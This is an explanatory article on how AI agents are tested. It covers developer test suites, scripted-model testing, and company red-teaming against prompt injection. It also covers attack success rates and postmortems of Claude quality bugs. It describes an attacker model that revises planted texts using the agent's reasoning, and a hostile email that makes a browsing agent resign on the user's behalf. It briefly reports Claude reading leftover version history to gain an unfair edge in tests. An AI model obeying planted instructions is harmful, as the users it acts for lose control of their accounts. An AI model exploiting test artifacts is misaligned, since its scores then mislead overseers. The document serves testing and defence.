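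Even a judge that notices a fault may have no suitable category to score it under. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. Its judge could score only whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its replies. In 220 test conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about faults in the shopping cart or the order confirmation, and it recorded 113 of these as low scores for tone. None of them stopped a release, because the automatic check that approved new versions didn't use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In one batch of 100 conversations, that check reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

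### What a score needs before a decision to deploy

A company deciding whether to deploy an agent needs an accurate success rate, not just a correct ranking. If an error raised every agent's score by 20 points, the ranking would stay the same, but the company might release an agent that fails a third of its customers.

Before relying on the test scores, the airline's testers should score an agent that does nothing, the reference solution and several known wrong solutions the same way as the real runs. They should also confirm that the test version of each tool changes the data whenever it reports a change. Most of these checks don't need a language model, so the team can repeat them after every change to the harness.

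The testers also have to save the final database and the agent's tool calls so that someone else can check the verdicts. Suppose the airline requires a 90% success rate and the agent passes 92 of 100 runs, but ten of those passes have no saved final state. The agent's success rate on those 100 runs could be anywhere from 82% to 92%, so the test doesn't show that the agent meets the requirement, even before allowing for chance. If a model judges the runs, people should review a sample of both this agent's passes and its failures. Ordinary code should count forbidden changes separately, since a high average can hide them.

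The test should give the agent the same memory and time limits it will have in use. Testers should also record the exact version of the test that produced each score. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 19 repaired tasks and resource limits recalibrated using Anthropic's method, now uses its version numbers for this purpose. If the first number changes, the tasks, tools or resources have changed and testers must run the agents again. If the second changes, they can rescore saved runs with the corrected oracle. If only the third changes, old results remain valid.

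## What developers' test suites cover

Agent developers also write their own tests. Most are short functions that call one piece of code and check the result, and they run again whenever somebody changes the program. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined such tests in 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications that use them. Hasan and Li also led the later study of MCP tool descriptions.

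### Ten ways to write a test

In June 2025, the researchers searched GitHub for agent frameworks and kept Python projects with at least 1,000 stars, two contributors and one test file. To find applications, they searched for code that imports one of these frameworks and found 7,397 projects. They removed duplicates, one-person projects and projects with little activity, which left 1,144. They then dropped 705 that had fewer than two test files. The results therefore leave out most of the projects that hardly test, although some of the 705 may have had tests under unusual file names.

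The frameworks contained 15,964 test functions and the applications 110,891. The researchers classified random samples by hand, 377 from the frameworks and 382 from the applications. They sampled each project in proportion to its number of tests. Ten applications held about 70% of the application tests and probably supplied around 270 of the 382, so the percentages for applications mostly describe a few large projects.

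| Pattern | What the test does | Frameworks | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Checks a result directly, for example for equality | 81.5% | 72.9% |
| Parameterized test | Repeats one check with several inputs | 28.7% | 26.1% |
| Negative test | Checks that bad input causes the right error | 27.4% | 22.9% |
| Test double | Replaces a component with a stand-in, such as a mock | 23.9% | 20.5% |
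| Membership test | Looks for a word or item in the result | 15.9% | 21.6% |
| Mock assertion | Checks that the code called the stand-in | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| Snapshot | Compares the output with a saved copy | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Value range | Checks that a number is within limits | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| Hyperparameter control | Sets the model's temperature to zero or close to it | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| DeepEval | Has a language model score the answer | 0.0% | 1.1% |

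The columns add up to more than 100% because one test can use several patterns. Eight of the ten patterns come from ordinary software or older machine learning. Only DeepEval and hyperparameter control deal specifically with the varying output of a language model, and hardly anyone uses them. The ten most popular frameworks differ significantly from the others only in using more mock assertions.

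Developers may rarely use DeepEval partly because of its cost, since every check calls a second model. Hasan and colleagues cite a price of nearly $79 per 1,000 evaluations with a leading reasoning model. Setting the temperature to zero costs nothing, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that agents' results still vary at that setting.

A test that runs the real model can also have a weak oracle. In one of the sampled tests, the agent has to call a tool twice and then reply "success" or "error". The test passes if the word "error" doesn't appear, so an agent that returned an empty message would pass.

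### What these tests would miss at the airline

The airline's developers could test `change_flight` with a mock, a membership test and a negative test like this:

```python
def test_change_flight():
    booking_system = Mock()
    booking_system.move.return_value = "Reservation updated"
    reply = change_flight(booking_system, "QX7R2M", "LX318", "05/06")
    booking_system.move.assert_called_once()
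    assert "updated" in reply

def test_impossible_date():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        change_flight(Mock(), "QX7R2M", "LX318", "99/99")
```

The mock replaces the booking system and always reports success, so `test_change_flight` would pass even if the real system failed to save the change, or if it read 05/06 as 6 May. The `assert_called_once` line confirms that the code contacted the booking system, but not that it sent the right flight.

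The membership test, `"updated" in reply`, allows for different wordings of a correct answer. It would also accept "Your reservation could not be updated."

The negative test checks that an impossible date causes an error. It can't catch the mix-up between 5 June and 6 May, because 05/06 is a valid date in both formats. None of these tests would catch a planted remark, since none of them runs the model or reads the remarks field.

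Mocks can replace the code that a test is meant to check. One sampled test, "Test MCP connection error handling", replaces the connection function with a mock that raises an error, then calls the mock and confirms that the error appears. The test never runs the program's error handling, so it would still pass if somebody deleted that code.

### Many tests for tools, few for prompts

Hasan and colleagues also recorded which part of the agent each test checked. Tools and similar resources, such as parsers and databases, accounted for 112 of the 377 framework tests (30%) and 149 of the 382 application tests (39%). The model, which does the planning, accounted for 18 framework tests and 19 application tests, or about 5% of each sample. In older machine-learning projects, 24 to 30% of tests check the model.

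About 1% of tests checked prompts. That is only about four tests per sample, so the true share could be between 0.3% and 2.7%. The classification adds some uncertainty too, because the two researchers who independently labelled part of the samples agreed only moderately on what each test was for, and a third settled their differences.

Four groups of components together account for 65% of framework tests and 75.6% of application tests. They include tools, workflows, outputs and logs, and limits such as timeouts and security checks. According to the study's abstract, tools and workflows alone take over 70% of the testing effort, but the detailed results don't support this.

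The lack of prompt tests matters because a prompt that works today may stop working when the provider updates the model. Hasan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary home assistant that turns on the lights when the user says "It's too dark to read". After an unannounced model update, the assistant sometimes asks instead whether the user would like the lamp on, but an ordinary test of the lighting tool would still pass.

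The 5% figure for the model probably understates how much developers test it, because the study counted only functions in files whose names begin with `test_`, and some teams keep evaluations in separate scripts. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) looked for all kinds of testing material in 157 open-source agent projects and found evaluations, benchmarks or something similar in 49.7% of them. Gemini-CLI, for example, has evaluations that check whether the agent picks the expected sequence of tools.

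Far fewer projects test for planted instructions. Dai and colleagues found conventional tests in 137 of the 157 projects (87.3%) and tests related to security or safety in 95 (60.5%), but tests for prompt injection and similar attacks in only eight (5.1%). Many of the security tests check limits in ordinary code. For example, Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, has tests that check whether it blocks forbidden sites and removes password fields from the page content it extracts.

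The safeguards themselves are much more common than tests with hostile text. At least 143 of the projects have approval or authorization controls. But in 123 projects, Dai and colleagues saw that an action that needs approval in interactive use might run without it through another route, such as an automatic mode. They present these as places to review, not as confirmed vulnerabilities. A test of the approval prompt would not cover the other route.

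*Tangent* (2026), by Rangeet Pan of IBM and colleagues, studied tests in open-source agent applications and found, like several other studies, that developers rely heavily on mocks. Huo and colleagues, who include Pan, report that roughly 7 to 8% of tests address security, performance, resilience or other requirements beyond basic function, and that most of those are security tests. This is compatible with Dai and colleagues' 60.5%, which is a share of projects. A project with one security test among a hundred counts fully towards the 60.5% but adds little to the share of tests.

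Huo and colleagues attribute the low share to practical obstacles. Performance tests need realistic workloads, and security tests need hostile inputs that are hard to write. To test resilience, developers have to make tools fail on purpose, which agent frameworks rarely support.

### Testing an agent with a scripted model

Developers can test more of an agent without paying for a model or coping with its variation. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, describe how to do this. The researchers work for BMW and Amazon Web Services. *Structural* testing looks at what happens inside a program, whereas *functional* testing looks only at what goes in and comes out. The method has three parts:

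1. The agent's software records the trajectory of each turn as a *trace* that a test can search.
2. A mock replaces the model and returns outputs that the developer has written in advance.
3. Assertions compare the trace with what should have happened, and a failed assertion can stop the release of a new version.

For the airline, a developer could script the model to call `get_reservation` and then `change_flight` for the 9:15. The test would check that the harness made both calls in that order and passed on the right date. If the trace shows the right date in the model's output but the wrong one in the tool call, the error must have occurred between the two.

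Kohl and colleagues combine such tests with the *test automation pyramid*, an older idea in software engineering. Developers write many quick tests of single components, fewer tests of components working together, and the fewest tests of the whole system. They run the quick tests first and continue only if those pass.

| Level | What runs | Airline example | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
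| Unit | One component | Does the date parser read "5 June" correctly? | Whether the booking system uses the same format |
| Integration | Several components, with a scripted model | Does the right date reach the booking system? | Whether a real model would make this call |
| End-to-end | The whole agent, with a real model | Is the 9:15 in the reservation at the end? | Requests and data unlike those in the test |

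*Behavioral Testing for Agents* (Donheiser, 2026) gives an example of a failure that the lower levels of testing can't detect. An updated agent passes all its unit tests, but in use it runs a web search whenever someone says "Hello". The code works as written, but the tests never used the real model to decide whether a search was needed.

A scripted model can also help test defenses against planted instructions. The developer can script the worst case, in which the model obeys the remark and tries to email the passenger's details to a stranger, and then check that the harness blocks the email. This tests the safeguard even if no one has yet written a remark that persuades the real model, but it doesn't measure how often the real model would obey.

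Kohl and colleagues support their method with qualitative case studies, which show that the tests can run automatically and help locate faults. The case studies don't show how many more bugs a team would find with this method.

### Pass marks, flaky tests and updates

Without an accepted standard, teams set their own pass marks, some of which apply only to a single answer. In one DeepEval test that Hasan and colleagues reproduce, a judging model checks that an answer about job applications names the right company and no other. The test passes if the judge's score is at least 0.7, but this threshold doesn't set how often the agent must answer correctly.

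Developers often retry flaky tests, a practice that Cole's conference talk *Testing GenAI Applications* criticises for hiding unreliable model responses. If an agent fails 30% of the time and the test allows three independent attempts, the test passes 97.3% of the time (1 − 0.3³). The customer gets only one attempt, and so still faces the 30% failure rate that the retries conceal.

Cole recommends recording real responses and replaying them to make the test repeatable, though the test then misses any later change in the model. The developers of AutoGen, one of the 39 frameworks, have used mocked models for the same purpose.

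Evidence on retesting is weaker. According to Forrester's *Please Test Your AI Agents Like At All*, which gives no figures, companies often rerun a fixed set of prompts and ideal answers only after a notable change, such as switching models or adding several new uses. If so, these teams could miss a provider's unannounced model update or a new tool description on somebody else's MCP server, because neither would prompt them to run the tests.

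The best information on private systems comes from *Measuring Agents in Production*, which draws on 20 interview-based case studies and a survey of 86 practitioners whose systems are in use. In 68% of cases, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Hasan and colleagues, who cite this research, say teams limit an agent's steps and have people check its work because automated release checks assume repeatable results.

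The survey also found that 70% of teams rely on prompting off-the-shelf models instead of training their own. For these teams, the prompt is one of the main ways to control the model. If they test prompts as rarely as open-source developers do, a large part of their work goes untested.

### Neglect or a sensible use of time

Developers have good reason to test tools first. A tool test takes milliseconds and gives a clear result, while a model test may need dozens of runs and an unreliable judge. Issue trackers also show plenty of real bugs in tools and harnesses. Hasan and colleagues partly agree, calling developers' choices a rational but incomplete adaptation.

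Developers also leave out tests that would be cheap, so cost doesn't explain all the gaps. Xiong and colleagues examined 700 points in the harness code of ten agents where the program chooses what to do based on the model's output. Developers can test these choices with a scripted model, but the existing tests never reached half of them and covered every possible outcome for only 25.6%.

Coverage was best where the possible inputs were easy to list. Tests tried every outcome for 38% of the choices about handling tool calls, but for only 18% of those about recovering from errors and 14% about coordinating the agent's work. These gaps matter because error recovery determines, for example, whether the airline's agent books a second change after a timeout.

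Using many mocks doesn't guarantee high coverage. OpenClaw's tests use many, but developers have to assemble a suitable set for each new situation, and the tests run 57% of the code that depends on the model's output. Kimi Code's tests run 93% of such code, and its developers have reusable fake models, local servers and helpers that produce realistic responses. Other differences between the two projects may contribute to the gap, but Kimi Code shows that much higher coverage is possible.

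Xiong and colleagues also built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for this code. They applied it to 100 functions in each codebase and found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. Developers had confirmed 69 of the new ones by the time the paper was submitted. Model use for the search cost about $82, and people also spent time checking the failures. One test exposed a bug in Browser Use without needing to run a model. Browser Use is supposed to remove passwords and other secrets from its saved history, but it missed any secret inside a list within another list.

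Some prompt tests take equally little effort. Tests in the oh-my-claudecode project check that the harness puts system instructions, file contents and the user's text in the right order when it builds a sub-agent's prompt, and that it rejects file paths containing line breaks. Such tests don't show how the model will respond, but they would catch some of the ways misplaced text gets into the context.

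Developers are therefore right to start with tools, but the difficulty of testing a model doesn't justify gaps in testing the code around it. This judgement applies only to open-source projects, because companies may test their private agents far more thoroughly or not at all. The production survey includes private systems, but it relies on practitioners' reports and doesn't measure what their tests cover.

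## How AI companies test their own agents

Open-source projects publish their tests, but the companies behind the leading models keep most of theirs private. Anthropic and OpenAI have described parts of their process. They run an agent repeatedly on a suite of tasks, test it with automated attacks and human red teams, release some products to a limited group first, and monitor what happens in use. A failure in use can become a new test task, and the simulated attacks continue after release.

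### Building a suite of tasks

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, started without a formal test suite. According to Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents, the developers first relied on feedback from employees and outside users. They then wrote tests for narrow behaviors, such as answering concisely and editing files correctly, and later for broader ones, such as over-engineering solutions.

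The guide recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. This can be enough at first because early changes to an agent often have large effects. By the standard formula for comparing two versions, about 46 runs of each are usually enough to detect a drop in the success rate from 95% to 75%, but detecting a drop to 92% takes about 1,055 runs of each. A suite that worked well in the first months will therefore miss most of the regressions that matter later.

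Each task should be clear enough that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and it should come with a reference solution that passes. If a leading model fails a task on all 100 attempts, Anthropic suspects a problem with the task before it suspects the model. In an attack test, testers hope that all 100 attacks fail, so they have less reason to suspect a broken test when that happens.

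Anthropic also advises testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't. For web search in its chatbot, the team used questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. Testing only the first kind might have produced an agent that searches for almost everything. The airline's testers could similarly pair each planted instruction with a legitimate one, such as a notice from the booking system that the customer must pay a fare difference. An agent that ignored every instruction in a tool result would then fail half the cases.

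Every run should start from a clean environment. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. Shared resources can also lower scores. If ten runs fail because the computer they share ran out of memory, the failures are all evidence of a single problem with the computer and don't show how well the agent performs.

Flaws in a test can also lower an agent's score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so nobody could reproduce their results exactly. After repairs to the grader and tasks, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Because all three changed, the two scores don't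 show how much each change contributed.

A harness bug can also make a new model look better than it is. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Buleandra, an Anthropic engineer, saw a new model score well above an older one and was about to report the gain to the research team. The transcripts showed that the new model routinely capped the number of rows its database queries returned by adding a `LIMIT` clause, which happened to avoid a bug in the harness. Much of the improvement disappeared once Buleandra fixed the bug.

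Interface problems can also affect the trials companies use to judge how dangerous a model is. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a biological risk trial in which participants used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult research problems. The teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic linked to the product and its tools and not necessarily to the model's ability. Faulty tools in such a trial would make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

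Anthropic prefers to grade an agent's result rather than the steps it took, because agents often find valid approaches that the designers didn't foresee. On one flight-booking task in τ²-bench, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result. The benchmark scored this as a failure, and an airline might do the same. However, checking only the result can miss a leak. The guide's sample suite for customer support also checks particular tool calls, such as a refund of no more than $100.

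### A model trained to attack the agent

OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has an agent that reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company trained a language model to attack it:

1. The attacking model proposes a planted text, such as a hostile email.
2. A simulator works out how the agent would behave if it met this text, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
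3. The attacker studies the record, revises the text and tries again, several times over, before settling on a final attack.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the attacker more likely to repeat whatever succeeded.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against the attacks that worked, and uses the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model.

In one attack found this way, the user's inbox contains an email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, follows the instructions and resigns on the user's behalf. It never writes the out-of-office reply, so here it would also have failed a check on whether it completed the user's task.

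The second step addresses a problem that stopped Dhouib and colleagues' attacker, which had nothing to learn from because it never succeeded. OpenAI's attacker can learn from failed attacks because it has access to the agent's reasons for declining. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning, so OpenAI expects its own attacker to find weaknesses before they do. This is plausible, but an attacker with better information can still miss a kind of attack that someone else thinks of. If the simulator misrepresents a page or tool in the real browser, the attacker will also miss attacks that would work in the real product.

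OpenAI reports that the trained attacker found strategies that appeared in neither its human red-teaming campaign nor outside reports, and that it could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the human attacks the trained attacker missed. It also gives no success rates from before or after the new training, so readers can't tell how much safer the update made the agent. OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

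When a company trains an agent against its own attacker, that attacker also becomes a weaker test of the agent. He, Wang and colleagues found that a model trained on the wordings one attacker used most became slightly easier to fool with an unfamiliar family of attacks. A fair test of the new Atlas agent would need attacks from a source not used in its training.

By July 2026, OpenAI had trained a more general attacker, the red-teaming model described in *GPT-Red* (2026). OpenAI developed it through *self-play*, in which models improve by competing against each other. It did so partly because its latest models had *saturated* the commonly used robustness tests, scoring so well that the tests no longer showed much difference between them.

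Anthropic's browser tests use a simpler method. Its internal "Best-of-N" attacker tries and combines many techniques already known to work, adapting as it goes, with 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic used it to compare versions of its Chrome extension. It needs no long training, but because it starts from known techniques, it is less likely to produce a new one.

### Human attackers, limited releases and monitoring

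People still find attacks that automated searches miss, as they did in Nasr and colleagues' competition. One of Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's abilities and risks, describes a live *bug bounty*, which pays outsiders for weaknesses they find. Bounty hunters adapt and have a reason to keep trying. But they choose which targets to attack and when to give up, so their success rates are hard to compare between models.

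A limited release exposes an agent to real websites and users while the possible harm is still small. Anthropic first offered its Chrome extension as a research preview, and when it launched a later version, it reported progress over the original configuration. Comparing two complete configurations shows users how much safer the product has become, but not whether the improvement came from the model, the safeguards around it or both.

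Safeguards against misuse and restrictions on who can use a model limit what a malicious user can ask for, but they don't protect an honest user whose agent reads a hostile web page. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations must apply for Mythos.

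After release, companies learn from users. Anthropic's guide compares several sources of information:

| Method | What it can reveal | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of live use | Problems that artificial tasks miss | Nobody knows the right answer for each run |
| A/B test (two versions for different users) | Whether users get better results | Takes days or weeks and needs many users |
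| User feedback | Problems nobody anticipated | Few users report, mostly about severe faults |
| Reading transcripts | Subtle faults and broken graders | Takes too long to cover most runs |

The first and third weaknesses are serious for silent errors. If an agent says it changed a customer's flight but didn't, the customer will not complain until she reaches the airport, and the monitoring software receives what looks like an ordinary confirmation. Monitoring works better against known attacks. OpenAI says that when it observes outside attackers using a technique, it can imitate the technique in its own tests and train against it.

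### Reading the published attack rates

Any published attack success rate depends on the kind of interface the agent was using (the surface), the number of attempts, whether the attacker adapted, and whether the company's extra safeguards were on. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports adaptive attacks separately for coding, computer use and browsing. VentureBeat gives several of the card's results. The figures for later models come from a summary of the Fable 5 card by Digital Applied (2026) and from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

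| Model | Surface | Conditions | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | Adaptive, 200 attempts, no extra safeguards | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Adaptive, 1 attempt, no extra safeguards | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Adaptive, 200 attempts, no extra safeguards | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Adaptive, 200 attempts, safeguards on | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
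| Fable 5 | Coding | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | General test by Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |

Attack success depended most on the surface the agent used. With 200 attempts and no extra safeguards, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 was 0% in coding and 78.6% when the model operated a graphical interface. Safeguards lowered the second figure by about a quarter, but it stayed above 50%. A company that published only the coding result would not warn users of the graphical agent about this risk.

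Opus 5's result in the browser is much better, but The Decoder's headline is stronger than a test of 129 scenarios can support. By the 3/n rule, zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and that limit applies only to scenarios and attackers like those tested.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test it includes. Opus 5.5 could at best match Opus 5 on tests where the older model already had a 0% attack success rate. Anthropic ran the Claude Code and computer-use tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the model more resistant than Opus 5, a slightly stronger claim than the card's.

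According to the same card, however, Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, and it refused malicious requests least often of the models compared. Refusing a malicious user and resisting text planted by a third party are separate abilities, so a model can improve at one while getting worse at the other.

### What a hundred attempts revealed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes a Gray Swan benchmark for agents that use tools. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt. They succeeded at least once 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63.0% of the time within 100.

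If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The first estimate is close to the measured rate, but the second is far too high.

Unequal targets are enough to explain the gap. Suppose the model gives way 7.5% of the time on 63% of the targets, and never on the other 37%:

- One attempt: 0.63 × 0.075 ≈ 4.7%
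- Ten attempts: 0.63 × (1 − 0.925¹⁰) ≈ 34%
- A hundred attempts: 0.63 × (1 − 0.925¹⁰⁰) ≈ 63%

These numbers match all three measurements to within half a percentage point. The match suggests that further attempts of the same kind would gain the attacker little, and that an average of 4.7% describes neither group correctly. It doesn't prove that the targets fall into exactly two groups, because other mixtures could fit three points as well. Opus 4.6's graphical agent shows a similar pattern. If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 200 attempts, but the attacks still failed in about a fifth of the cases.

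The curve doesn't show why attacks on the remaining targets failed. The model may have recognised those attacks every time. But a target would look just as secure if a tool never delivered the planted text, or if the attacker's goal was impossible with the tools available. Suppose the text never arrived for 20 of every 100 targets. The attacks would then have succeeded on 63 of the other 80, or 79%. A log of what reached the model would show where the text never arrived.

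### Why the figures don't make a league table

These rates are a poor basis for ranking companies, since even Anthropic's own figures are hard to compare with each other. On Gray Swan's tests, the rate fell from 63.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.0% for Opus 5, partly because the first figure allows the attacker 100 attempts and the second only 15. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6, and it used a new benchmark in judging this. Scores on a new benchmark can't be compared with scores on an old one, so a comparison is meaningful only if both models took the same test.

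Companies can also count different things. For its Chrome extension, Anthropic divided the number of successful attacks by the number each model encountered. This sensibly leaves out attacks that never reached the model, but it gives a lower figure than the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. A rate of 0.41% with 200 attempts per scenario could be either measure. If it is the share of scenarios, the agent is very hard to fool. If it is an average over all attempts, there were 0.82 successful attacks per scenario on average, and anywhere from 0.41% to 82% of the scenarios may have had at least one.

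The companies also use different attackers. OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, while Anthropic's Best-of-N attacker combines known techniques. A company that builds a better attacker will report a higher attack success rate for the same agent, so ranking companies by that rate would favor those that test less thoroughly. A fair comparison of two companies' agents would need the same attacker, tasks, number of attempts and treatment of safeguards. The test would also have to be hard enough to show differences between the agents, and OpenAI says common tests are no longer hard enough for its models.

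The rates are more useful for comparing two versions of one company's agent on an unchanged test. The fall from 2.09% for Opus 4.8 to 0.41% for Fable 5 is useful in this way, provided Anthropic didn't train Fable 5 against the test's attacker.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone with access to a released agent can attack it, and a successful attack proves that the agent has a weakness. A failed attack proves little, and an outsider usually can't tell whether the model or a safeguard around it stopped the attack. Outsiders also can't reproduce the companies' own figures, because the attacking models and most of the attack texts are private. One reason to keep them private is that published attacks would help real attackers.

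Selected organizations see more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Frontier Design tested Opus 5.5 before its release. According to Mowshowitz's review, the system card for Mythos 5.2 has sections on a METR report about the model's capabilities and on testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. A capabilities report can be thorough without covering prompt injection, so an outside evaluator's name in a card doesn't mean that anyone has checked the attack rates.

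Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that, while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside organization, the company came across a set of cybersecurity test runs that its earlier search for runs with internet access had missed.

In its account of testing the Atlas agent, OpenAI doesn't say how many attacks it tried, what share succeeded before and after the new training, or how often the retrained agent refuses legitimate work. An evaluator with access to the records could publish these figures without revealing the attacks, and could also count how many planted texts reached the model.

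## Failures that testing missed

Reports on failures in released products can show that a failure is possible, and sometimes why a test suite missed it, but not how common it is. They also leave out the faults that tests caught, because a company has little reason to write about a bug that never reached a customer. Three of the six cases here affected or exposed customers. In the other three, researchers demonstrated an attack without harming any users. Tests can also cause problems themselves. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that in 2026, errors in test environments let some AI companies' evaluations affect outside systems.

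### Three bugs in the servers behind Claude

Claude Code and other products send their requests to servers that run the model on several kinds of chip. In August 2025, three bugs in this infrastructure overlapped. They changed the model's output before any harness received it, so to developers the model seemed to have got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them, and the last column of the table gives a test that could have exposed each one.

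| Bug | What went wrong | Extent | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long contexts | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Check which servers handle a short request |
| Misconfigured servers | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, or obvious syntax errors in code | Some requests to three models | Search answers for characters that don't belong |
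| Faulty token selection | The most likely next token sometimes dropped out | Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly two other models | Compare the fast selection method with an exact one |

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't start investigating until late that month. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes a status notice about a 56.5-hour period when Opus 4.1 might have given malformed responses or had trouble calling tools in Claude Code. A developer who saw a malformed tool call during that period could easily have spent the day looking for a bug in the harness.

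Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. The evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to the conversations in which users had trouble.

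At first, testers could have learned little from an average success rate. Suppose an agent completes 95% of its tasks, each task takes one request, and every misrouted request fails. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the success rate falls to 94.2%. By the standard formula for comparing two versions, detecting that fall takes about 13,800 runs before the change and another 13,800 after it. If testers sent the same tasks directly to each group of servers, a few runs would be enough, because every task sent to the wrong group would fail.

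The misrouting also harmed some users more than others, because once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, and some had many.

A workaround hid the token-selection bug for months. Engineers added it in December 2024 after noticing that the most probable token occasionally disappeared at temperature zero. In August 2025 they removed it because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper bug in the fast selection method. The deeper bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behavior could change when engineers turned on debugging tools. The same prompt might fail once and then work, so rerunning a failed prompt was a poor way to look for the bug.

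Anthropic has switched to the exact selection method and added a test for unexpected characters. It also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers, where a routing error would show up.

### A harness that kept discarding the model's reasoning

In March and April 2026, users complained again that Claude had become worse. This time the model and its servers were fine. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, which affected Claude Code and two related products:

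- From 4 March to 7 April, Claude Code used medium reasoning effort by default instead of high, to shorten long waits. Internal tests had shown slightly lower quality, so this was a deliberate trade-off that users turned out to dislike.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly removed the model's earlier reasoning from some conversations.
- From 16 to 20 April, a new line in the system prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100.

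The second change was supposed to save money. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the harness was meant to clear old reasoning once and then go back to sending the full history. Because of a bug, it cleared old reasoning on every turn after that and kept only the latest block. Claude went on editing files and calling tools, but with less and less record of why it was doing so. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. These problems don't have to produce an error message, so a test that checked only for crashes or invalid tool calls could have passed.

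Users found the problem before Anthropic did. Neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced it at first, because two unrelated experiments interfered. One of them, a change to how Claude Code displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even testing the same build as outside customers didn't reveal it. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

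The faulty code had passed reviews by people and by software, unit tests, end-to-end tests and automated verification. A fairly simple test could still have caught it, using a scripted model and a fake clock:

```python
def test_reasoning_survives_a_long_break():
    session = Session(model=scripted_model, clock=fake_clock)
    session.send("Fix the date parser")
    fake_clock.advance(minutes=61)
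    session.send("Continue")         # scripted reasoning: "REASON-2"
    session.send("Check the tests")  # scripted reasoning: "REASON-3"
    session.send("Finish up")
    assert "REASON-2" in session.last_request
```

The test needs three messages after the break. The faulty harness always kept the latest block of reasoning, so "REASON-2" disappears only once "REASON-3" has replaced it. A test that stopped one message earlier would still find "REASON-2" and pass.

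Anthropic later gave the faulty changes to its automated code reviewer. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew which changes to submit. A fuller trial would also count the false alarms the reviewer raises on harmless changes.

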